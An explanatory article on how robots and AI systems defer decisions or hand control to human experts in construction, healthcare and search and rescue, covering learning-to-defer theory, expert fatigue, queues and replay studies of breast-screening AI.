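# Handing control from robots and AI systems to human experts in construction, healthcare, and search and rescue

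## What handing over control means in the three sectors

Some robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems pass a decision, or control of a machine, to a person when their output is uncertain, when a part fails, or when conditions fall outside their design limits. Engineers have built such systems for construction, healthcare, and search and rescue for much the same reason, which is that a person should be able to catch mistakes the machine would otherwise make.

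In construction, *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that drills holes in a façade and was tested on a laboratory mock-up. The software uses a camera to find a mark on the wall and accepts a detection only if the confidence score is above 0.85. When something hides part of the mark, an operator in a virtual-reality headset can reselect the target, correct the arm's position and restart the drilling routine.

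The healthcare example is AI software from the American company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions in Utah. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system first checks the patient's prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in the state.

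For search and rescue, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a tracked robot exploring tunnels. In one scenario, the robot passes an intersection, meets obstacles and gets stuck in a narrow passage. A person watching remotely can free it by placing a waypoint on the map for it to drive to.

### Deferral and handover

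Deferral means that a system declines to decide or act on a case and passes it to a person. The Utah prescription is a deferral because the request goes to a clinician. It stays unchanged while the clinician reads it, although the patient may be running out of pills. In a plain refusal, the system turns the case away without passing it to a clinician. Doctronic's system does this when it cannot match the patient to the name on the bottle, and it gives a technical-support address instead.

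A handover of control transfers authority over a running task or machine from the system to a person. It is harder than deferral because the machine keeps moving while the person works out what is happening. Chen and colleagues limit their robot arms to 8 centimetres a second during contact with the wall. Their emergency stop acts in about 120 milliseconds, in which time an arm at that speed travels roughly one centimetre. If an operator needed three seconds to look up and identify the problem, the arm could travel 24 centimetres, and the problem might no longer be the one that set off the alarm.

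*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) asks for control to be transferred within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. It notes that both the AI system and whoever takes control may be uncertain during the transfer.

Takeover is the person's side of a handover: noticing, understanding the situation and acting. What follows is often teleoperation, in which the person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. Shared control is different again, since person and robot both contribute commands to the same task under fixed priority rules. Chen and colleagues write the blend as

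*u* = α*u*ₕ + (1 − α)*u*ᵣ

where *u*ₕ is the human command, *u*ᵣ the robot's command and α the human share. With α at 1 the operator is teleoperating, and with α at 0 the robot works alone. The share stays constant within each stage of the job and changes only on a listed condition, such as stable contact with the wall. If the operator squeezes a grip button, the human command replaces the blend altogether. Even then the limits on speed and force still apply, and the emergency stop outranks everything.

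*Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming* (Matsumoto and Riek, 2022) uses an older definition of shared control, which covers only tasks that either party could do alone under ideal circumstances. That condition also matters for handovers, because a person who could not do the job unaided is poorly suited to take it over.

### The steps of a handover

A trigger is the condition that starts a handover. Some triggers are simple. Chen and colleagues' controller treats the drill bit as jammed if the motor current stays above 5 amperes for more than two seconds, then stops pushing and pulls the bit out. Triggers that depend on a system's estimate of its own competence are much less certain. Matsumoto and Riek give the example of a hospital that buys a new type of patient monitor that was not in a telemedicine robot's training data. The robot may misread the monitor, and neither the robot nor the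 clinician can easily predict whether it will.

The trigger is part of a deferral policy, the rule that sets which cases or moments go to a person, who that person is, and what happens if nobody responds. The deferral rate is the share of cases or operating time that the policy passes to people. A policy can fail through a missed deferral, where the system keeps a case and gets it wrong although a person would have got it right, or through an unnecessary deferral, where the system passes on a case it would have handled correctly.

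The request must then reach someone. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), a remote-driving experiment with 16 participants, a warning sound played when a score for conditions around the robot rose. Sound suits an operator sitting alone at a screen, but Matsumoto and Riek point out that it suits a clinician less well because it can interrupt a conversation with the patient.

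The person also has to notice the signal among the other demands on their attention in a hospital. Matsumoto and Riek cite a finding that clinicians in emergency departments are interrupted as often as every four minutes, and an alert about a robot adds another interruption.

Understanding takes longer than noticing. It requires situation awareness, which means knowing the machine's state and surroundings and what will happen next. An operator who has been watching closely may have most of it already, while one who was doing something else must rebuild it from the screen. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface intended to shorten that work for a robot that bolts pipes together. It shows the robot's joints in a live three-dimensional model beside the arm camera's view, with a running plot of forces and tightening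 torque.

The person can act only then, and taking control carries its own risk. If the hand controller and the tool point in different directions, the arm may lurch at the first command. Pagliara and colleagues therefore have the operator connect the controller when its stylus and the tip of the bolt driver are aligned. In some stages, the person cannot take full control. Chen and colleagues list only the emergency stop as an override while the drill is in the wall.

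After the first action, the machine needs to reach a steady, known condition before work resumes. This step is called stabilisation, and for a drill it usually means backing out of the hole. Control can then return to the system, provided that the operator and the system both register the change. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of two-armed teleoperation, the robot handles give the operator a tactile cue while robot assistance is active, and authority returns to the operator when the assistance ends. Without such a signal, a person may let go of a machine that is still waiting for commands.

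When nobody answers, the system enters its fallback state, such as a stop or a withheld prescription. According to the consultancy RegDesk, medical device regulators use the narrower term "fallback mode" for the condition a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. A lost connection needs its own fallback. Pagliara and colleagues' robot continues to follow the last reference it received, which keeps the arm stable. This is sensible for an arm with a fixed target position but could be dangerous for a vehicle whose last command was to drive forward.

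### Who starts the handover, and who must approve

A system-initiated handover depends on the machine detecting its own trouble, while a person-initiated one requires somebody to be watching. Many designs allow both. Sensor checks can return control of Chen and colleagues' robot to its operator, who can also take control with the grip button. In Utah, the software, a patient, or a pharmacist can send a case to a physician.

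Jiang and colleagues studied handovers that only the person could start. Their 27 participants each watched four recorded missions and could place one waypoint in each. The simulated robot never asked for help, but most participants, especially novices, said afterwards that they would prefer it to ask. Relying on the observer proved risky in one scenario, where the robot did not get stuck but chose a long tunnel it had already explored. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the choice, and the robot covered more ground by itself than with human help.

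Roles can be fixed before the work starts or changed during it. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that decide from moment to moment who should lead and who should assist. Chen and colleagues' operator instead chooses a mode for each part of the job before it starts. Even good evidence that such a division of labour works cannot show that a robot would have recognised when to ask for help.

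A system waits for a person who must approve every action, but it carries on unless a supervisor intervenes, so an inattentive supervisor is a much bigger problem than an inattentive approver. In the bolting sequence described by Pagliara and colleagues, a person must give approval after each step. Doctronic's agreement moves from approval to supervision. It requires a physician to review renewals before they reach the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and after they reach it for the next 1,000.

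Approval also has a weakness, because an approver who says yes to everything adds delay and very little protection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), lists automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system without checking, among the hazards of automating treatment.

### How the sectors differ

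| | Construction | Healthcare | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often minutes; seconds once a tool is in contact | Days for a repeat prescription; seconds or minutes for breathing support | Varies with the terrain, the battery and the condition of casualties |
| Communication link | Usually short and fairly reliable | Good for software; critical for remote examination or surgery | Often weak or broken underground and in rubble |
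| Who counts as an expert | Someone who knows both the trade and the robot | A licensed clinician with the right specialty | An experienced robot operator who understands rescue work |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, unless the machine holds a load or stands on unstable ground | Often for paperwork; sometimes not during treatment | Usually for the robot; not always for the people it is looking for |

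The sectors differ most in what happens when the machine stops. A stopped excavator is usually safe, but an operation that stops partway may leave a patient with an open wound. The FDA's examples of automatic control include ventilators that adjust oxygen and machines that adjust anaesthetic, and switching these off could injure the patient. In such cases the fallback has to keep some treatment going until a clinician arrives. A stranded rescue robot harms nobody directly, but its search stops and it may block the only passage.

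The word "expert" also covers very different people. In medicine, the legal test is a licence, though this does not prove skill at correcting an AI system. Construction robotics has no equally settled test. Chen and colleagues' ten operators were novices at teleoperation who had 20 minutes to get used to the headset, plus practice trials, so their results are weak evidence of how a skilled driller would perform.

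In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues grouped people by self-reported experience, and only five of the 27 counted as experienced. Confidence would have been a bad way to choose among them. Of the 19 participants who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0 and experienced operators 6.8. But only the experienced operators' waypoints brought a statistically significant gain in ground covered over leaving the robot alone.

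### The claim, and two kinds of success

The case for deferral depends on the testable claim that a system that defers makes fewer serious errors than either the machine or the person alone. This can be true only if people do better than the machine on the cases they receive. Testing the claim requires comparisons with both the machine alone and the person alone, but many experiments include only one. Jiang and colleagues compared assisted robots with an unassisted robot, but did not test a person driving the whole mission by hand. Chen and colleagues tested automatic, shared and manual drilling, and found that automation performed best in good conditions while shared control performed better under heavy disturbance, but they fixed the roles in advance.

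"Fewer errors" can also mean either greater reliability or greater safety. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines dependability as the "ability to perform as and when required" and notes that some uses of the word include safety. Pagliara and colleagues include safety in dependability. They define reliability as the probability of completing the task, and safety as the avoidance of damage to equipment or surroundings.

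Dependability, which means that the task gets done, is better kept separate from safety, which means that nobody comes to harm. A drilling robot that stops at every shadow may be safe but never finish a wall. A rescue robot may complete its map but injure a casualty by pushing through rubble. The distinction is less clear in healthcare, because a prescription that never arrives can hurt a patient just as a wrong one can. A safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) therefore has to cover the harm caused by waiting as well as by acting.

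## Theory: when deferring to a person reduces errors

The theory of deferral covers which cases a person is likely to handle better than the machine, and how a system could learn to identify them from past records. Most of it concerns single decisions, such as making a diagnosis or choosing an object to pick up, where the situation doesn't change while the person thinks.

### Rejecting uncertain cases

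Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, considered a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, which may also reject a case without answering. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. If the classifier gives its most likely category a probability of *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. It should therefore reject the case when

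1 − *p* > *c*

If rejecting a case is a tenth as bad as making an error, the classifier should answer only when its answer is at least 90% likely to be correct. No other rule gives fewer errors for the same share of rejected cases.

Many robots use a rule of this form, including the façade-drilling robot that accepts a mark on the wall only above a confidence score of 0.85. But a score of 0.85 does not necessarily mean the detection is right 85% of the time. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each category can then do better.

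Chow's rule also does not account for who receives a case or how good they are at that kind of problem, because the cost *c* is the same for every case.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost with the person's actual performance and called the result learning to defer. The loss over a set of cases is

*L* = Σ [(1 − *s*) ℓ(*y*, *m*) + *s* ℓ(*y*, *d*)]

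where *y* is the right answer, *m* the machine's answer, *d* the person's answer and ℓ the penalty for getting it wrong. The switch *s* is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection with a fixed cost is the special case in which the person's loss never varies.

Their example is a skin-cancer detector that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the machine should answer despite its uncertainty. Bias raises the same problem, since deferring more cases from one group of patients does not help them if the doctor judges that group unfairly. The experiments simulated an accurate decision-maker, a heavily biased one and one whose accuracy varied between groups.

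Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule. For a case *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the machine's best answer is right, *q*(*x*) the probability that the person is right, and *c*(*x*) the cost of asking. The system should defer when

[1 − *q*(*x*)] + *c*(*x*) < 1 − *p*(*x*)

A machine should defer to a person when the person's expected error plus a penalty for asking is lower than the machine's expected error. The machine's uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether it should defer. A machine that is 95% likely to be right should still defer to a person who is 99% likely to be right, if the penalty for asking is small. A machine that is only 60% likely to be right should keep the case if the person is 55% likely to be right.

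The person may also have information the machine lacks, for instance from examining the patient. That is a good reason to defer to them, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because the system has to predict when the information will help without having it.

### A worked example

A system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. It defers 200 cases, which contain 35 of those errors, and keeps 800, of which it gets 15 wrong. If people err on a share *h* of the deferred cases, the total number of errors becomes

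15 + 200*h*

If people err on 10% of the 200 deferred cases, they make 20 errors and the total falls from 50 to 35. If they err on 20%, they make 40 errors and the total rises to 55. Deferring breaks even when people err on 17.5% of these cases (35 ÷ 200), which is the machine's own error rate on them.

Whether deferring to a person reduces errors depends on that person's error rate on the deferred cases. A radiologist who errs on 3% of ordinary scans could easily err on 20% of the scans that a machine defers, because blurred or unusual images are hard for both to read.

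The machine's choice of cases matters just as much. If it deferred 200 cases at random, they would contain about ten errors, and the break-even rate would drop to 5%. A person who errs on 10% of them would then raise the total number of errors to 60. Even with the better selection, 165 of the 200 deferrals are unnecessary because the machine would have been right. If the person's 20 errors are spread evenly across the deferred cases, 16 or 17 of them replace a right answer with a wrong one.

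A combination that makes fewer errors than the machine alone may still make more than the person alone. The machine makes errors on just under 1.9% of the cases it keeps. If the person would make errors on only 1% of those, they would make 28 errors by handling all 1,000 cases, compared with 35 for the combination. The combination would still save four-fifths of the person's work, which may be the real reason for using it.

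Deferring also takes up an expert's time. When people err 10% of the time, each deferral prevents 0.075 of an error on average. If an error is as bad as losing 100 minutes of an expert's time, a consultation is worthwhile only if it takes less than seven and a half minutes. All errors also count equally in this calculation, so a fall from 50 errors to 35 could still do more harm than good if the new errors are more dangerous than the old ones.

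### Why training needs a surrogate

A computer trains a deferral system by making many small adjustments to a model, each of which should reduce the loss. A plain count of errors is almost useless for guiding these adjustments because it jumps when a decision flips but otherwise stays the same. Most small adjustments change no decision, so the count usually doesn't show which direction is better.

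Engineers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the error count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the errors themselves. Mozannar and Sontag found such a surrogate by treating "defer" as one more category. The model divides a total share of 1 among the ordinary categories and the option to defer. For each training case, the loss is

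−log π(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] log π(defer)

Here π is the share the model gives to an option, *y* is the right answer and *m* is now the expert's recorded answer. The square bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for finding the right answer, and the second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases the expert got right.

Suppose the machine's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance. Minimizing the loss gives the machine's answer a share of 0.7 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.37, and the expert a share of 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.47. The expert's share is larger, so the system defers, as the optimal rule requires.

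The theorem assumes that the model can represent any rule. Real models are more limited, which is one reason to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of a population with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained by itself is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If the deferral rule sends the larger group to the expert, the classifier only has to fit the smaller one.

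Consistency does not guarantee that training will find this solution. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several established surrogates lack a stronger property called realizable consistency. Minimising one of these surrogates may therefore miss a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule, even if the limited family of models contains it.

Training a model to defer is harder when there are several experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard method adds a term to the training loss for every expert who was right. A case that five experts got right therefore carries six times the training weight of a case that none got right, and adding a duplicate expert changes what the model learns. One proposed correction rewards only the top-scoring expert, but this can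 prevent the model from learning when to defer to a specialist who is rarely needed. The paper's own method estimates each expert's reliability separately. It beat the standard loss in all 36 matched comparisons on a set of clothing images, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of how it would perform in a hospital.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot that plans with a language model needs a way to tell when its plan is doubtful. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. In KnowNo, the answers are possible next actions. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

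The method needs past cases in which the right action is known, say 99 of them. The engineer records how poorly the model scored the right action in each case, sorts these numbers from best to worst, and takes the 90th as a cut-off. When a new instruction arrives, the set includes every action that scores no worse than the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its right action is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains the right action at least 90% of the time.

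The guarantee holds even if the language model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets of possible actions, so the robot asks for help constantly. The guarantee is also an average across instructions. A robot could meet the 90% target if its sets contained the right action for 94% of routine instructions but only 54% of the one in ten that are unusual. Finally, the guarantee covers only whether the set contains the right action. The person might still choose the wrong one, or the robot might drop what it picks up.

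The assumption about future cases, called exchangeability, is that shuffling them together with the old cases would make no statistical difference. This becomes less plausible on a building site as the building goes up. It would probably be false for a rescue robot that was calibrated in intact corridors and then entered a collapsed one.

A newer approach needs no separate calibration set. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) let a system learn during use how far to trust a language model's confidence, from experts' answers to deferred questions. They measured confidence by asking a model each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. On a set of medical questions, agreement was a nearly worthless guide to whether an answer was right. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two small models was right 79% of the time and the smaller one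 68%.

### Tired experts

The optimal rule assumes that the person's reliability depends only on the case. If reliability also falls as the person handles more cases, each deferral makes the next one a little less useful. In the worked example, an expert who errs on 10% of the first 100 deferred cases and 25% of the second 100 makes 35 errors, which eliminates the entire benefit of deferring.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds expert fatigue into the deferral policy. The simulated expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one version, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. The policy uses both the current case and the number of cases already deferred in the session to decide whether to defer. It learns by trial and error to get as many answers right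 as possible while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits.

The comparison covered four image collections, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. Each method's score was its accuracy averaged over different divisions of work, from all human to all machine. On photographs in 100 categories, the fatigue-aware policy scored 74.0 out of 100 and the best older method 71.0. On slides of colon tissue, the scores were 84.1 and 83.2.

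The advantage depended heavily on how fast the expert tired. In a further test on the photographs, the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, and the scores were 72.4 and 67.4. With an expert who stayed above 80% throughout, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8, and mixing human and machine decisions brought no visible gain over leaving every decision to one of them.

These simulated experts were much simpler than people. They were as likely to err on an easy image as on a hard one, and every image tired them equally. Zhang and colleagues also tried a published fatigue curve in which radiologists' detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Their policy still performed better than the alternatives, but they applied the curve to a simulated expert looking at colon slides.

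### Experts whose skill changes

A person's accuracy can fall with fatigue or on a bad day, improve with practice, and recover after lunch. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

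The system keeps track of whether the expert's recent answers were right and uses this to decide whether to defer the next case. It receives this feedback only for cases it deferred. The evaluation compared it with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time, on three tasks with simulated experts.

| Task and pattern of expert accuracy | Ignoring time | Tracking the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, first annotator's pattern | 90.4% | 93.7% |
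| Photographs, second annotator's pattern | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, third annotator's pattern | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The percentages measure accuracy. The X-ray figures measure how well the system ranks patients who have a condition above those who do not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Mou and colleagues took the X-ray expert's pattern from a study of tired trainee radiologists and then exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart.

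The photograph test has the strongest link to real behaviour because, after the simulation, it replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator in their original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, close to the simulated gains, although the third was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern over time. When the researchers withheld all feedback about the expert's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, such as during a sudden lapse. A hospital would therefore need good records of how its own staff's accuracy varies during a shift, and Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such records to monitor individuals. Another drawback is that the system keeps more cases when it rates the person as less reliable, so its own estimate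 reduces human oversight.

A system that stops deferring to someone gets no new evidence about their accuracy, so it cannot detect when that accuracy recovers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that addresses this by making some choices at random. The method allows experts to come and go and their skill to change, and it learns only whether the option it chose was right. Under several technical assumptions, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight, but halving the bound on the gap takes roughly eight times as many cases.

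The random choices would be hard to accept in medicine. Under the main theorem's schedule, the system has a one in ten chance of deciding its thousandth case at random, choosing among all possible answers and all available experts. A hospital could limit the random choices to extra consultations, but the theorem as stated would no longer apply.

### Queues for scarce experts

In the basic rule, the cost of asking does not depend on how many other cases are waiting. Saketos and colleagues add a queue, where deferred questions wait for a limited pool of experts and each question adds a cost for every round it waits. The best policy defers only when the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the consultation fee plus the cost of the extra waiting the question will cause.

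In their simulations, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a consultation and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finished a question in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the system should defer whenever the chance of a machine error is above 25%. With it, the threshold is about 31% when the queue is empty and rises as the queue grows. When the queue is full, at eight questions, the system has to answer the question itself.

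A deferral policy tested on a quiet day will behave differently during a rush, when the machine handles cases it would otherwise have passed to an expert. This may be the best use of scarce experts, but someone should check how many errors result at the busiest times.

The system also gets no feedback on the answers it keeps, because no expert checks them. If early luck makes a confidence level look safer than it is, the system may keep accepting answers at that level and never correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the machine's accuracy until they have enough expert answers. On the medical questions, relying on the model's stated confidence alone led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best method.

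The model assumes that experts are always right. In practice, experts tend to be tired when the queue is long, and Saketos and colleagues do not model that combination.

### Gaps in the records

Standard training for deferral needs the expert's answer to every training case, which real archives seldom have. A hospital that already filters cases by machine has human decisions mainly on the cases it sent to people, which are likely to be harder. A model trained on those cases could underestimate how well the hospital's clinicians would do on ordinary ones.

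*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and an extra source of information for that expert, such as a paid database search. Both the expert and the source have a fee. Past records show only some of the sources. The usual remedy is to give the observed records extra weight, but this makes the estimates noisy. The paper's method instead uses one expert's unaided answers as a reference, because they are available for every record.

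Suppose the reference expert fails on 20% of cases. Another option errs on 10% of the cases where the expert succeeds and 60% of the cases where the expert fails. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. Records without the paid information still help estimate how often the reference expert fails.

The method fills in missing advice but not missing expert decisions, because it requires every expert's unaided answer on every record. It also requires the records to include the reasons for acquiring extra information. This condition fails when a doctor orders another test because a patient "looks wrong" and the records don't capture that impression.

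### Unfamiliar inputs and manipulation

All these methods estimate reliability from past cases. When a new kind of case appears, such as the hospital monitor that was missing from a telemedicine robot's training data, the machine's estimates of its own reliability and the person's may both be wrong. The drift-tracking method does not help, because it assumes that only the expert changes, not the task. The optimal rule is still correct in principle, but the probabilities it requires are unknown.

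*Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists unfamiliar inputs and deliberate manipulation among the conditions that degrade current deferral methods. An attacker could alter inputs so that the system sends cases to a weaker expert, runs up costs or floods the experts with work. Flooding is especially troublesome because it can cause harm even when the machine gives no wrong answers. Once the queue is full, genuine problems wait or go through unchecked.

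In 2025, Montreuil published a defence with a proof that the defended system recovers the optimal policy under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to mislead a model. A new type of monitor or a collapsed corridor can change the input much more. In such cases, adding a separate check that the input resembles the training data is probably safer than relying on the deferral rule alone, though this check can fail too.

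### What the theorems leave to measurement

The theorems show that the best policy is to compare the expected errors of the person and the system and choose whichever has the lower one, if the probabilities are right. They also show that some training methods would learn this policy with enough data and a flexible enough model. They do not give the error rates for a particular hospital, building site or rescue team.

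The most important number is the person's error rate on deferred cases, and small trials give only an imprecise estimate of it. If people make five errors on 50 deferred cases, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%, which includes the break-even rate of 17.5% from the worked example. With 20 errors in 200 cases, the interval narrows to roughly 6% to 15%.

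People never see the cases that the machine keeps, so measuring missed deferrals requires sending a random sample of those cases for human review. The reviewers should work under normal conditions, with the usual interruptions and caseload, since a rested expert in a quiet room may do much better than the same person late in a shift. Replays of recorded medical cases can supply some of this data, but the clinicians in the records did not know that a machine had found the case difficult, and that knowledge could change their answers.

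The formulas also assume that the person answers in time. For a moving robot, designers therefore also need to measure how long people take to notice, understand and act. And if a system sends people only the difficult cases for years, their skill on the rest may fade, so an error rate measured at the start could become out of date.

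## Replays of recorded medical cases

Researchers use replays to estimate how a deferral policy would have performed on patients whom doctors have already seen. They collect old scans, the readings doctors gave at the time, and a later result, such as a biopsy, that shows who had the disease. They run the AI on each scan and apply the policy. They count the AI's answer unless the policy defers to the doctor, in which case they count the doctor's recorded answer. They then compare the errors in these combined answers with those of the AI alone and the doctor alone.

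A replay puts no patient at risk and can cover thousands of cancers, which a trial would take years to collect. Its main weakness is that no doctor receives the cases the AI defers.

### Decision referral in German breast screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used 1,193,197 mammograms (breast X-ray exams) from eight sites in Germany's national screening programme. In that programme, two radiologists read each exam independently, and suspicious exams go to a conference for a decision. Six sites supplied the data for training the AI, setting its thresholds and running a first test. The other two supplied 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams for an external test.

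The method, called decision referral, gives each exam a score between 0 and 1 and applies two thresholds. The AI files exams below the lower threshold as normal and issues a "safety net" warning for those above the upper one. The rest go to a radiologist, who does not see the AI's result. In the main configuration, 97% of cancers in a separate validation set scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of normal exams scored below the upper one. The AI is therefore expected to file about 3% of cancers as normal. The method finds more cancers overall only if the warnings catch more cancers that the radiologist would have missed than the automatic filing loses.

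| External test | Cancers missed | False alarms among normal exams | Exams correctly filed as normal by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 12.8% | 6.6% | none |
| AI alone | 15.4% | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main thresholds | 10.2% | 5.7% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, fewest false alarms | 13.2% | 4.1% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, fewest missed cancers | 6.7% | 9.0% | 44.5% |

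The AI alone did worse than the radiologist on both kinds of error, but the main combination of the two did better than either alone. The theory of deferral predicts this result when the AI is weak overall but strong on the cases it does not pass to the radiologist.

The study's baseline was one radiologist's reading before the conference, not the whole screening process. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so double reading counts as finding every cancer, and the replay could not show whether the AI would find cancers that both readers missed. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic normal report and every warning. In practice, a warning would appear only after the radiologist had judged the exam unsuspicious, and the radiologist could dismiss it. The whole gain in cancers found depends on those warnings. The company Vara funded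 the study and employed several of its authors.

### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, introduced CoDoC, which a hospital can add to a diagnostic AI it cannot modify. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. It uses these to estimate the ranges of scores in which the clinician does better than the AI, and it defers cases in those ranges to the clinician.

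Suppose the AI reports cancer whenever its score is above 0.5. Just below 0.5 its answer is always "no cancer", so deferring those cases can catch missed cancers but may add false alarms. Just above 0.5, deferring can remove false alarms but may lose cancers. CoDoC balances the two by maximising

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and λ sets how much that matters compared with clearing healthy people. When there are few cancers to learn from, many different thresholds fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates to choose among them. This gave nearly the same results as a plain threshold search, the approach Leibig and colleagues used, when there was plenty of data, and better results when there was little.

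The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, taken between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. That period extends past the next three-yearly screening, so it includes cancers that the original readers missed. This helps explain why the miss rates are much higher than in the German study. The CoDoC rows below use the settings that favour fewer false alarms.

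| UK test | Cancers missed | False alarms among healthy women | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 37.3% | 7.2% | 1 |
| AI alone | 35.1% | 6.1% | 0 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 32.4% | 3.9% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 35.6% | 3.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 31.7% | 3.1% | 0.7 |

Deferring to double reading gave the most convincing result. It missed about as many cancers as double reading alone, cut recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and needed a third as many readings. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the preprint's results imply a fall of about 20%.

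The case for deferring to the first reader alone is weaker. Dvijotham and colleagues call its accuracy superior to that of double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload, but by their figures it would miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers. In their statistical test, they also counted a result as "non-inferior" if it was worse by less than 0.05. For false alarms, a margin of five percentage points would allow more than twice the rate under double reading.

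In a smaller American test, CoDoC and the radiologists each found 96.7% of cancers, while CoDoC cut false alarms from 15.5% to 9.1% and human readings by 53%. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so the result is weak evidence about rare misses.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI products on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka. Deferral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three products without a significant loss of sensitivity, but brought no improvement for the two strongest. To find out whether a better policy could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted up to ten separate deferral ranges directly to the test answers. Even with this unfair advantage, the gain was close to zero. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

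Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, described the tests as covering "hypothetical medical settings". No radiologist in them worked with CoDoC.

### Replays from 2025 and 2026

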